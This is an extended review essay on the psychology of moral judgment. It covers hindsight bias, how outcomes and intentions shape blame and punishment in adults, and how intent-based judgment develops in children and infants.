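Agreement between the two kinds of rating does not show which judgment comes first. People might decide that Anne stole the peaches intentionally and then infer that the theft depended on what she wanted. The study that separated the two judgments gives some reason to doubt this, because people who simply translated one into the other would have given the same answer to both.

Of the available explanations, this one covers the most cases with the fewest assumptions. Morality still has an influence, but on the imagined alternatives that people use to identify causes rather than on the concept of intentional action. Knobe, too, has argued that moral judgment affects what people regard as a cause. The two sides still disagree about where moral judgment has its effect, and few experiments can distinguish between the possibilities.

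None of the explanations implies that people think the chairman aimed to cause the harm, and few people say the harm was his intention. In this respect, people distinguish the side effect from the goal, even though they use "intentionally" for both.

### From harm back to the mind

In the chairman's story, readers learn about the side effect, and what he thinks of it, before it happens. Usually, observers see the outcome and have to guess what the agent knew. In *Mental states*, a review of when people consider state of mind, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) call this backwards inference. On this view, a harmful outcome inclines people to condemn the agent, and as they do so they revise their judgement of what he intended or how reckless he was.

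The review cites experiments by Markus Kneer and Machery in which an agent acted the same way but caused either minor or severe harm. People thought the agent was more negligent when the harm was severe. This difference in how they judged his state of mind explained some, but not all, of the extra punishment they wanted for him.

People who know the outcome also judge the risk differently. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, given the evidence available at the time. About a quarter said yes. Others received the same evidence but were also told that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. More than half of them judged the city negligent. Instructing people to beware of hindsight made little difference.

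Legal training does not protect against this. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit to 167 American magistrate judges, told different judges different outcomes of the appeal, and asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand. The judges tended to choose the one they had been told. Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave professional judges stories about foreseen side effects, modelled on Knobe's. The judges were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful, and more likely still when the harm was worse. This is more troubling in judges than in laypeople, because under criminal law the severity of a harm is supposed to have no bearing on whether the defendant intended it.

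The studies of judges measure different things. The magistrates overestimated how predictable an event had been, while the judges in the later study didn't have to estimate predictability because the agent in the story knew what would happen. The later study concerns a version of the side-effect asymmetry, so all the disputes about what "intentionally" means in that asymmetry apply to it too.

### Hindsight or a reasonable inference?

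Learning from outcomes is not always a mistake. Suppose the woman in the garden burns a pile of leaves, and the fire spreads to a neighbour's shed. Suppose also that half of all gardeners are careless with fires, and that a fire spreads 20 per cent of the time when the gardener is careless and 2 per cent of the time when she is careful. A neighbour who knows nothing else about her should have put the chance that she was careless at 50 per cent before the fire. Afterwards, by Bayes' rule, he should put it at

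(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.91.

He has good grounds for thinking worse of her, because careless people cause most of the fires that spread.

But if he had watched her soak the ground and keep a hose ready, he would know that she was careful, and the fire would give him no reason to change his mind. If he then insisted that anybody could have seen the fire coming, although he would have agreed that morning that the risk was small, he would be showing hindsight bias.

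He may reasonably conclude that burning leaves is more dangerous than he had thought, but it does not follow that she knew or should have known this. Kupfer and colleagues explain that many American and British courts used to make the same distinction about dog bites. They did not hold an owner liable the first time a dog bit someone, because although the bite showed that the dog was dangerous, the owner could not have known this beforehand.

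Researchers can detect an error only if they tell participants how much care the agent took and what she could have known. Many stories about accidents leave this out, and participants who then assume carelessness may be reasoning well. In *Judging accidental harm*, Margoni and Surian (2021) separately varied whether the agent took due care and whether she had information from which she could have foreseen the bad side effect. People condemned careless agents more, although none of the agents meant any harm.

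Kupfer and colleagues report that several researchers now think psychologists have overlooked negligence. On this view, much of the apparent influence of outcomes comes from people thinking that the agent could and should have been more careful. The review also mentions a problem for any theory in which bad outcomes affect judgments by changing how people see the agent's mind. Outcomes strongly affect how much people blame and punish, but barely affect how wrong they think the act was. Margoni and Surian asked about both wrongness and punishment and found that carelessness counts against the agent, so if harm made the agent seem more careless, it should also make her act seem more wrong.

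The flood study comes closest to isolating the error, because both groups had the same evidence about the risk. But the two groups answered different questions. Someone might think a precaution isn't worth ordering and still feel, after a town floods, that somebody should be held responsible.

### Do people assume intention by default?

Evelyn Rosset argued in 2008 that people have a general bias towards seeing intention. On her account, they automatically assume an action is intentional and need time and effort to conclude that it was an accident. She showed people sentences like "she woke the cat", which could describe something done on purpose or by accident. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to say that the person acted on purpose, even for things that usually happen by accident.

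The bias would help explain why people read intentions into bad outcomes, since few would consider an innocent explanation. Later evidence has mostly gone against it, including the response times from Malle and Holbrook's study and from the 2012 experiments in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*. If people assumed intention first and only then considered an accident, they should have recognised unintentional actions more slowly than intentional ones, but they recognised them faster. Time pressure should also have made them see more intention, but it did not.

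A bias may appear only with certain sentences. "She woke the cat" has a person as its subject and an active verb, and English speakers often use that form for things done on purpose. A reader in a hurry may be responding to the grammar, in which case we would learn little from her answer about how she interprets an event she sees for herself.

A general bias toward assuming intention would not explain how people judge the chairman. People with that bias should tend to see intention in the help story too, but more than nine in ten of the Germans who read that story did not.

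## When do blame and punishment follow the outcome rather than the intention?

Two people can do the same thing in the same state of mind and still receive very different punishments because of what happens next. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, imagines Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar, drive home drunk and lose control of their cars on the snow. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face between two and a half and 15 years in prison. Philosophers call this moral luck, because the difference in their punishments depends on something neither man controlled.

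Knowing about the girl may make Peter seem more reckless than Hal. But someone who thinks the two behaved equally badly may still hesitate to give them the same sentence. So the weight people give to an outcome seems to depend on which moral judgment they are making.

### From a desire to a death

In his 2015 review, Cushman describes a causal chain that runs from desires and beliefs to a plan, an act, and finally an outcome. In his example, a man wants money, doesn't care about his uncle, and believes he will inherit when his uncle dies, so he poisons him. People rely on different links in this chain for different moral judgments.

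People judge a person's character mostly by what he wants. Someone who has hoped for years that his elderly neighbour will have a heart attack has done nothing wrong, but the wish alone counts strongly against him. Judgments of character and wrongness can also differ when someone does act. People think poorly of a rich man who engraves his own face on a marble tabletop, although they consider the act permissible. They can also condemn the character of someone who would kill one person to save several, while praising the act.

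When people judge whether an act was wrong, they consider the act and the beliefs and desires behind it, including how much harm the agent expected. They judge a nephew who poisons his uncle's tea to have acted about as wrongly whether or not the uncle drinks it. When they decide how much to punish the nephew, they also consider whether he caused a death. Punishment depends on whether the agent caused the harm and usually increases with its severity.

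Someone who wants and plans a harm may still not be fully responsible for it. If a large tumour gives a man an overwhelming urge to attack people, he may want and plan the attack, yet he seems less responsible than he would without the tumour. Cushman suggests that people think he has less causal power over his actions, though the evidence is still indirect.

### The welding experiments

Before Cushman's experiments, developmental psychologists thought that adults base moral judgments mainly on intention. Attribution theorists thought that adults first ask who caused a harm, and blame nobody if no harm occurred. Cushman noticed that the two groups had asked participants different questions. Developmental psychologists usually asked whether someone had behaved wrongly or badly, while attribution theorists asked about blame, responsibility and punishment.

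He used eight stories to test whether the question matters. In one of them, Jenny has to weld a piece of metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. The story varies whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether it does. In the harmless versions, the partner happens to let go in time. Each participant read all eight stories, each with a different combination of belief, desire and outcome, and answered one kind of question on a scale from 1 to 7. There were 160 participants per question.

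The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained. In Experiment 3, harm always occurred, and the last column refers to whether the agent caused it.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? (Experiment 1) | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? (Experiment 1) | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How permissible was it? (Experiment 2) | 63% | 21% | 3% |
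| How much punishment? (Experiment 2) | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| How wrong was it? (Experiment 3) | 64% | 18% | 6% |
| How much blame? (Experiment 3) | 25% | 3% | 56% |
| How much punishment? (Experiment 3) | 36% | 10% | 36% |

The outcome affected people's judgments of blame and punishment far more than their judgments of wrongness and permissibility. Blame fell more than wrongness when Jenny meant to burn her partner and failed, and rose more when she burned her partner by accident. But her state of mind still mattered most. In Experiment 2, belief and desire together explained 68 per cent of the variation in punishment, more than three times as much as the outcome.

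These percentages are specific to these stories. A worse injury, or a vaguer account of what Jenny believed, could have given the outcome more weight. Cushman also averaged the ratings of at least ten people for each version of a story, so the figures don't show how much individuals differed.

Participants might have taken "blame" to mean only that someone caused the outcome, without judging them morally, as when people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. The results for punishment make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because "punishment" has no such second meaning.

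Belief mattered more than desire in most of the results. In Cushman's example, it is wrong to serve a guest a cake that you believe is poisonous, even if you don't want to hurt anyone, but it isn't wrong to serve one that you merely hope is poisonous and don't believe is. But the stories may not separate belief from desire completely, because readers who learn that Jenny expects to burn her partner may assume that she wants to.

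Attribution theory also predicts that intention should affect blame only when the agent caused harm. But in the first two experiments, intention mattered about as much whether or not harm occurred. Participants blamed Jenny for trying to burn her partner even when she failed, and blamed her slightly for burning her partner by accident.

### When the victim dies anyway

Cushman suspected that people look for a cause only when there is a harm to explain. If so, an attacker who fails to hurt a victim should receive less blame when the victim suffers the intended harm in another way than when the victim is unharmed. People would look for the cause of the harm, find that it was not the attacker, and pay less attention to what the attacker had meant to do.

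In Experiment 3, Jenny's partner lets go of her piece of metal but then picks up another hot piece and is burned by it. Participants gave Jenny markedly less blame and punishment than when nobody was hurt. Ratings of wrongness fell only slightly, and belief and desire affected these ratings about as much as before.

Experiment 4 tested the same idea with a new story. Brown, a runner, is sure that poppy seeds will kill his rival Smith and sprinkles some on Smith's salad, but Smith is not allergic to them. In one version Smith is fine, and in the other he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, which he is allergic to. For each version, 200 participants imagined they were on a jury and chose Brown's prison sentence, from none to life.

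Sentences tended to be shorter when Smith died, but the overall difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). There was a clearer difference in how many people gave Brown no prison time: 34.5 per cent when Smith died and 19.5 per cent when he lived. When Cushman repeated the experiment with 100 people per version, the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Among people who did send Brown to prison, sentence length did not differ reliably between the versions.

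Cushman calls this effect "blame blocking". It is the strangest of his findings and has weaker evidence than the others, since Experiment 4 used only one pair of stories. In the version where Smith dies, some participants may also have thought that their job as jurors was to decide whether Brown was guilty of killing him. The printed version of that story mistakenly says that Brown, not Smith, is allergic to hazelnuts, which could have confused some participants if they read the same error.

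Cushman explains the four experiments with a two-process theory. In one process, people start from a harm, identify who caused it and condemn that person. In the other, they start from an action and condemn the agent for what she believed and wanted. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility rely on the second process, while both processes contribute to blame and punishment and can compete. On a single-process theory, by contrast, people combine what they know about cause and intention before they condemn anyone.

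The two-process theory predicts an inner conflict when people judge an accident, because one process leads them to condemn the person who caused it and the other leads them to excuse her. Cushman cites a 2007 brain-imaging study he carried out with Liane Young and others, which found signs of this conflict only for accidental harm.

### The path model of blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose that people judge blame by answering a series of questions about an event, and that each answer determines what they need to know next. Suppose again that the woman in the garden burns some leaves and a neighbour's shed catches fire.

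1. People notice an event that violates a norm, in this case the damage to the shed.
2. They ask whether someone caused it. If lightning started the fire, they may be upset, but they have nobody to blame.
3. If the woman caused it, they ask whether she did so intentionally.
4. If she did, they consider her reasons. She deserves little blame if she burned the shed to stop a larger fire from reaching a house, and a great deal if she did it out of spite.
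5. If she did not, they ask whether she had an obligation to prevent the fire and whether she had the capacity to, which includes being able to foresee it.

People don't always work through every step before blaming someone. "He forgot his wife's birthday" implies that the man didn't do it on purpose and that he was supposed to remember. In a school shooting, it is clear who caused the harm and that the act was intentional, so people can blame the gunman at once.

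The model also explains how people can blame someone who did not directly cause a harm. If a pit bull bites a child in a park, people may blame the owner because she could and should have kept the dog on a leash.

Malle and colleagues think blame has this structure because people who blame others have to justify it. Someone can say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but it would be unacceptable to blame a particular person without saying why. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the path model, adds that blaming can harm the critic, the offender and the community, so communities set standards of evidence for it.

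One strength of the path model is that it distinguishes negligent harms from unavoidable accidents. Cushman's 2008 theory predicts little blame when the agent neither wanted nor expected the harm, but people blame a careless driver much more than someone who could not have avoided an accident. Cushman later praised the path model for including negligence, which he describes as a failure of planning. A negligent person follows a plan that she should have rejected, and would have if she had thought more carefully about the consequences.

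### Testing the order of the questions

Malle's group tested whether people want information in the order the model predicts. Participants read about events that violated a norm and could ask any question to help them decide who was to blame. They first asked mainly who or what had caused the event. If they knew a person had caused it, they asked mainly whether the person had acted intentionally, and if they knew the act was intentional, they asked about the person's reasons. For unintentional events, they often asked whether the person could have prevented the event, but they also asked about background details and whether anyone else was involved.

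In another version, the researchers offered participants particular kinds of information, which they could accept or decline. Participants accepted the kind that the model predicted more often and faster than the other kinds, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

The researchers also tested how people revise blame when new information changes their minds about whether an act was intentional. Most people who read "Eric broke Monica's arm" assume it was an accident. They took longer to revise their blame when they learned Eric's reason for doing it than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. According to the model, this is because a reason implies he did it on purpose, so people have to reconsider his intention. The delay remained even when such reversals were far more common than other kinds of new information, so surprise is not a good explanation.

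People in these experiments lowered their blame in response to excuses as readily as they raised it in response to incriminating facts. Their final ratings matched those of people who had received all the information at once. This counts against theories in which people want to blame someone and interpret the evidence to justify that blame.

All these results came from the laboratory that proposed the model. They are better evidence of what people want to know than of how they judge an event when they already have all the facts. Barbara Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* argues that people may instead go back and forth between considering who is to blame, what caused an event, and how it could have gone differently. On that view, blaming someone could affect what people see as the cause.

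Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, raise another possible exception. In the path model, people start from a violated norm and look for the person who violated it, so it is not obvious why they would ever blame the victim. Malle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who focused on what a rape victim could have done differently were more likely to think the rape was preventable, and so blamed her more. This finding fits their claim that blame depends on whether someone could have prevented an event, but it does not explain why people consider the victim's choices at all when the rapist acted intentionally.

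### What would tell the theories apart?

Cushman makes no claim about which questions people ask first, so knowing that order does not decide between his theory and the path model. The two differ more clearly over how an outcome affects judgment. On Cushman's theory, causing harm counts against the agent in itself. On the path model, the outcome matters because it determines what event people are judging and because it can be evidence of the agent's motives or carelessness.

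The path model can accommodate blame blocking, although the finding seems at first to favour Cushman. Malle and colleagues treat an attempt as an event that people can blame someone for. Brown's attempt, which was clearly intentional, is the only event to judge if Smith lives. But if Smith dies, people may instead judge the death, which Brown did not cause.

Cases of intended harm don't distinguish the theories well either. People blame Jenny more if she burns her partner on purpose than if she tries to and fails. Carelessness can't explain the difference, because she meant to do it both times. But Malle and colleagues can say that burning someone violates a stronger norm than trying to, and in practice this is hard to tell apart from saying that the burn itself adds to the blame.

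Cases in which someone causes a planned harm by accident are a better test. Suppose George is about to stab his enemy when a jogger bumps into him, making him fall forward and kill the enemy with the knife. George wanted the death, expected to cause it and did cause it, so all three factors in Cushman's experiments are present. Yet people blame him somewhat less than if he had stabbed his enemy as planned. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the fatal movement being unintentional. A simple list of belief, desire and outcome cannot explain the difference, but Cushman's later chain can, because George's plan did not cause the movement in the usual way.

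The theories also differ about accidents in which the agent's carelessness stays the same and only the outcome changes. Malle and colleagues point out that outcomes had modest effects in many older studies. In a meta-analysis, the average correlation between blame and the severity of the outcome was 0.17.

They also criticise how some of those studies varied the outcome. In one, a homeowner shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. People blame him more if the man turns out to be her boyfriend than if he is a burglar with a long criminal record. But the homeowner also misjudged the man only in the boyfriend case, so people may blame him for jumping to a conclusion. Young and colleagues found in 2010 that an agent's false belief increased blame even when no harm followed. When the belief was false, people blamed the agent about equally whether the outcome was bad or neutral.

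### Judging both outcomes side by side

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery studied how carelessness affects these judgments using a story about two mothers. Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, and Beth's is still standing there when she returns. Some participants read about only one mother, while others read about both and rated each.

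The table gives the standardised effect of the outcome in each group. It also gives the percentage of people who rated both agents the same, in the bath story and in a story about two toymakers who use paint without testing it for lead.

| Judgment | Effect, one mother | Effect, both mothers | Same rating, bath | Same rating, paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 83% |
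| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% | 90% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% | 55% |

People who could compare the mothers seldom thought the drowning made Anna more blameworthy. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't really believe in moral luck for blame or wrongness, and that those who read only one story make a mistake caused by hindsight.

A further study, in which 566 people each read about only one mother, supports this explanation. Those who read that the boy had drowned put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent among those who read that he had not. The first group was also more likely to say that Anna should have believed the risk was high, which amounts to calling her negligent. However, the two groups did not reliably differ about what the mother had actually known or believed.

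In the toymaker story, differences in perceived risk and negligence accounted for the effect of the outcome on blame and wrongness, but for only part of its effect on punishment. The result for blame is therefore close to what the path model implies, while the remaining effect on punishment is what Cushman's theory implies. The analysis can't show that people judged negligence first, because they answered the negligence questions after making their moral judgments and might have been justifying them.

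Judgments of blame resembled judgments of punishment in Cushman's experiments, but judgments of wrongness in Kneer and Machery's. The wording may partly explain this. Cushman asked how much "blame" the agent deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she was, and they mention unpublished findings that people give more weight to outcomes when the question uses "blame". The stories also differ. Anna takes an obvious risk, while Jenny either expects to burn her partner or thinks the welding is safe.

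Outcomes may matter more in practice than they did in the side-by-side comparisons. People usually learn what happened to one driver or one child, and never see the case in which things went better. Participants who read both stories could also see that only the outcome differed, and some may have given equal ratings to appear consistent.

Some people apparently think that a worse outcome should bring a harsher punishment, perhaps for reasons unrelated to guilt, such as deterring others. More than a third of people punished the two mothers differently even when they compared them, and nearly half did so for the toymakers. When researchers asked about the general principle after the toymaker story, 64 per cent agreed that two people who differ only in luck deserve equal punishment, compared with 83 per cent who agreed that they are equally blameworthy.

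### A game with dice

Stories also leave readers to estimate how likely a harm was. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) avoids this problem by using a dice game. One player divides $10 between herself and another player by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually produces a selfish split, another a fair one, and the third a generous one, but any die can produce any of the three splits. The other player can infer what she intended from the die she chose, and can then respond.

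Punishment depended on the accidental result of the roll as well as on the player's intention. Hindsight is a less likely explanation here than in the bath story, because the choice of die shows which split was likely. The player also could not have rolled more carefully. This is the best evidence that outcomes can affect punishment without first changing what people think about the agent's state of mind or how careful the agent was.

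However, the responding player has a personal stake, unlike the readers of a story. A player who ends up with very little may want to even out the money or may be disappointed, and acting on either could look like punishment for the outcome.

### When the act itself seems wrong

Intention matters less when people judge acts that seem impure. According to Cushman, most people think that someone who unknowingly serves a guest a dangerous allergen has not acted wrongly, but they tend to say that a man who sleeps with his long-lost sister without knowing who she is has acted quite wrongly.

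Researchers often conclude that people judge harm by intention and impurity by outcome. Cushman doubts this, because people seem to condemn acts such as incest, eating the family dog or spitting on a religious icon in themselves, rather than for their outcomes. If he is right, purity is a separate exception to judging by intention, and we can learn little from it about how much weight people give to outcomes.

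### What the judgments might be for

Cushman suggests that people judge character, punishment and wrongness by different parts of an action because these judgments have different functions. People judge character to decide whom to trust, and what someone wants is a good guide to how they will behave. People punish to change how others behave. Punishing by outcome may help to teach people, perhaps because they have little reason to be careful if they are punished only for harms they intend. Cushman also suggests that the idea of a wrong act may have begun as a way for people to regulate their own conduct.

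*To Punish or to Leave* tested part of this proposal with a two-dice version of the game. Some participants could take money from the player who rolled or give her money, while others decided whether to play with her again. The researchers predicted that punishment would depend on both the intention and the outcome, but that the decision to play again would depend only on the intention, since an unlucky roll reveals little about what someone will do next. They concluded that the two responses rely on different mental processes.

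Choosing partners is also central to Gibson's argument in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment*. The philosopher Marcelo Fischborn had proposed that about 400,000 years ago, human ancestors could detect when someone violated a norm and felt motivated to punish the offender. About 200,000 years ago, as groups grew larger, they also began to consider whether others would accept the punishment. Intentions play no important part in the early stages of Fischborn's account. Gibson argues that people considered intentions from the start, because they were already able to and it would have been useful.

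The evidence that our ancestors could tell intended actions from accidents before moral judgment evolved comes mainly from chimpanzees. In one experiment, chimpanzees had learned that a marked box contained a reward. When an experimenter marked one box on purpose and another by accident, the chimpanzees preferred the one marked on purpose. In another experiment, they were less upset when someone dropped a grape while offering it than when he pulled it away. If chimpanzees and humans inherited this ability from a common ancestor, it is around six million years old, much older than moral judgment.

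Judging people by their intentions would have been useful because accidents are poor guides to future behaviour. A hunter whose spear accidentally wounds a companion may still be a good partner. Someone who shares a carcass only because he can't keep the others away from it is probably a bad one, even though everyone gets some meat. Punishing offenders is riskier than avoiding them, and each person would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. Gibson therefore thinks that choosing good partners explains the origin of moral judgment better than punishment does, and that people who did punish benefited mainly by showing that they were good partners themselves.

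This argument makes an early role for intention plausible but does not establish it. Gibson accepts that even if an ability was available and useful, this may be only weak evidence that ancestors used it for a particular purpose. The grape experiment is also imperfect, because the experimenter pulled the grape away in the comparison condition instead of dropping it on purpose.

Gibson also overstates the contrast between punishment and character by citing Cushman's work as evidence that deserved punishment depends little on whether a harm was intentional. In the welding experiments, people punished mainly for what the agent believed and wanted, and less for the outcome. If early humans punished this way, they would have needed to recognise intentions to decide on punishment as well as to choose partners. That would support Gibson's claim that intention mattered from the beginning, but weaken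 the case that choosing partners was the main reason.

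## How does the weight given to intention vary with age and society?

In 1932 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported that young children think it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose. Older children think the opposite. Many researchers have since found that children come to judge more by intention and less by results between about four and ten. Piaget thought that young children learn what is wrong from what adults punish, and that adults tend to punish when something gets spoiled. As children learn to cooperate with peers, they start to see things from other people's point of view, and so to consider what they meant to do.

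This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on infants. If one-year-olds can work out where a circle is heading when it jumps over a barrier, a four-year-old should be able to tell that a child who spilled some ink didn't mean to. Part of the explanation is that Piaget made one stain much bigger than the other, so a child who gave intention some weight could still have condemned whoever made the bigger stain. When later researchers removed such complications, even three-year-olds took some account of intention. But four-year-olds still condemn accidents more often than eight-year-olds do, and psychologists disagree about why.

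### The ball and the mirror

In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard two illustrated stories, one about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs, but it breaks his mother's mirror. Cliff throws a ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. Other pairs were about taking an apple, pushing someone over and spilling paint.

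The researchers first asked whether the boy wanted the mirror to break and whether it did. They left out any story for which a child got either answer wrong. They then asked, in random order, whether the boy should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy". The table shows the percentage of children who said yes, using only each child's first answer about the first story.

| Question | Accident | Failed attempt |
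|---|---|---|
| Is he naughty? | 34% | 77% |
| Should he be punished? | 53% | 56% |

Like the adults in the welding experiments, the children gave the outcome more weight when deciding on punishment than when judging naughtiness. The researchers measured this at each age by adding two differences: how much more often children called the failed attempt naughty than punishable, and how much more often they called the accident punishable than naughty. The total was zero at age four, 26 percentage points at five, and 46 at eight.

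Across all the stories, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points between the ages of four and eight, while condemnation of failed attempts rose by about 20. But the order of the stories made a big difference. When an accident came first, older children condemned it less (a correlation with age of -0.40), but when a failed attempt came first, age made no difference to how children judged it (0.03). For the second story, only judgments of failed attempts changed with age. Cushman and colleagues suggest that a young child who has just condemned Jack for accidentally breaking a mirror then notices that Cliff didn't break anything. They hadn't predicted the order effect, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

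The results for four-year-olds are the least certain. The researchers had to leave out 28 per cent of the four-year-olds' answers, compared with 2 per cent of the eight-year-olds'. In a preliminary study, some four-year-olds denied that a boy had wanted to break a mirror even though the story said he had, as if they found it hard to believe anybody would want to.

### Does naughtiness come before punishment?

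The researchers compared two explanations of the change. Under the parallel hypothesis, children start to consider intention in all their moral judgments at the same time, as they would if they were just getting better at a general skill such as understanding other people's minds. Under the constraint hypothesis, children first come to believe that wrongness depends on intention, and this then limits whom they are willing to punish, so a child who has decided that Jack isn't naughty has less reason to punish him.

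One test used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between age and one judgment disappears after accounting for the other judgment. Judgments of naughtiness accounted for 98 per cent of the link between age and punishing accidents less, but judgments of punishment accounted for only 27 per cent of the link between age and calling accidents naughty less often. With the first story alone, the figures were 75 and 28 per cent.

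The other test varied the order of the questions. When asked about punishment first, 52 per cent of children wanted to punish the boy who had caused an accident, compared with 30 per cent when they had just said whether he was naughty. Order had no such effect on whether they called him naughty, which 27 per cent did when asked that first and 24 per cent did after the question about punishment. Four-year-olds showed no sign of this difference between the questions, and among five-year-olds it fell just short of statistical significance.

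Both results favour the constraint hypothesis, but the second is better evidence because the researchers assigned the order at random. The mediation analysis compares children of different ages at one time, so it cannot show that any child's judgments of naughtiness changed before her judgments of punishment. Age was also more closely related to judgments of naughtiness than to judgments of punishment, and a weaker relationship is easier to explain away. Researchers would need to follow the same children for several years to be sure which judgment changes first.

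The word "naughty" also makes the children's answers harder to interpret, because the question was about the boy, whereas the adults in the welding experiments judged the act. Adults judge character mostly by what someone wants, so children who called Cliff naughty and Jack not naughty may have been judging the boys' character.

### Why would a child condemn an accident?

Some psychologists think children come to excuse accidents because they get better at understanding what other people think and want. Two studies found that children who do better on tests of this ability also judge more by intention. But the children in the Boston analysis had all just said, correctly, that Jack didn't want to break the mirror, so those who still condemned him must have failed to treat that as an excuse.

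Others think that children need enough self-control to set aside their first reaction to the broken mirror. Cushman and colleagues accept that both abilities probably contribute, but argue that neither explains why children's judgments about punishment change later than their judgments about naughtiness, since both judgments require the same understanding of Jack and the same self-control.

This argument is weaker against the self-control explanation than against the understanding explanation. A broken mirror may create a stronger urge to punish than to call someone naughty, and if so, the same growth in self-control would change judgments of naughtiness first. Answering the question about naughtiness might also give a child time to calm down before deciding on a punishment. The Boston results are therefore clearer evidence against the simple parallel hypothesis than for the claim that children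 acquire a new idea of wrongness.

In 2009 Gavin Nobes and two co-authors proposed that three-year-olds already judge by intention, and condemn accidents only because they assume bad outcomes come from carelessness. Children in their experiments condemned accidents less when they were told the person had been very careful. Many also mentioned care when they explained their answers.

Cushman and colleagues reply that some of these stories changed the cause of the accident as well as the care taken. In one, a girl drops a puppy either because she is holding it with one hand or because it jumps while she is holding it securely. In the careful version, children may excuse her because the puppy caused the fall. Nobes and colleagues also varied intention, for example by having a child crash either his own bicycle or a stolen one. Stealing a bicycle is wrong whether or not anyone crashes it, which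 could explain why even the youngest children were so sensitive to "intention".

The objection about carelessness still applies to Jack, since the story doesn't say how careful he was, and a child may reasonably think that boys shouldn't throw balls near mirrors. Carelessness is a weaker explanation for why the order of the questions matters, or why adults punish a player for an unlucky roll of the dice. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary how careful the agent was while keeping the cause of the accident the same, and ask about both naughtiness and punishment.

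Young children also judge failed attempts harshly. When a failed attempt was the first story, about 70 per cent of children at every age condemned it. Cushman and his co-authors think this is because young children react automatically to bad acts, such as pushing someone, as well as to bad outcomes. A child has to know an act's goal to recognise it as an attempt to break a mirror. But this reaction only adds to her disapproval when she notices a bad goal, and doesn't lead her to excuse someone who had no bad goal. On this account, infants can identify goals years before children accept the lack of a bad goal as an excuse.

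The evidence for such a reaction is mixed. In one study, young children mostly thought it acceptable to hit an animal that likes being hit, which suggests they were considering more than the act. In another study, young children mostly thought it wrong to hit a person who could not feel hurt.

The question researchers ask also matters with even younger children. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, three- and four-year-olds judged puppets by their intentions when asked about niceness and punishment, but did so less consistently when asked which puppet they liked, perhaps because they liked a puppet for its looks. Infants cannot answer questions about niceness, so researchers often have to rely on which character the infants seem to like.

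### Do infants prefer helpers?

The hill experiments, in which one character helps a climber and another hinders it, relied on this kind of preference. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a 2025 replication by 37 laboratories, found that 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper, no more than chance would predict. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead of a climber, 55.85 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up the hill, which did not differ from chance either. The laboratories had to exclude from the analysis nearly half of the 1,018 infants they tested.

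Infants who show no preference for the helper may still understand the climber's goal, since they might not care who helped or might just reach for the nearer character. If they had clearly preferred the helper, but not the character that pushed an object uphill, that would have been evidence that they understood the goal. Without that preference, evidence that infants understand goals has to come from other methods, such as the barrier experiments, which don't depend on infants preferring one character to another.

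Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different story and measured looking instead of reaching. Infants watched puppet shows over a video call. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always ran off with it. When the infants then saw the two rabbits side by side, they looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

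This is a strong result for such a small group. It doesn't contradict the large replication, because the infants were older, the story was simpler and looking at someone isn't the same as choosing them. But the preference became much less clear when one of the rabbits was slightly inconsistent. In a second experiment, with 48 infants, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Infants still looked longer at the more helpful rabbit in the main analysis (12.0 against 9.6 seconds), but the helpful rabbit's share of their looking, 54 per cent, was not reliably above half. They also did not look longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and infants showed no preference.

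Woo and colleagues say that meta-analyses that include failed replications still find an overall preference for helpful characters. At least one of these meta-analyses dates from 2018, before the 37-laboratory study.

Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that infants judge by intention, because the helpful rabbit both means well and leaves the bear with its ball. An infant who just liked happy endings would look at it too. Failed attempts are a better test. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) describes experiments in which characters tried to divide things fairly or unfairly, but failed. Infants of nine months, and even of four months, preferred the character who had tried to be fair. After what happened to the hill experiment, these findings need testing on a similar scale.

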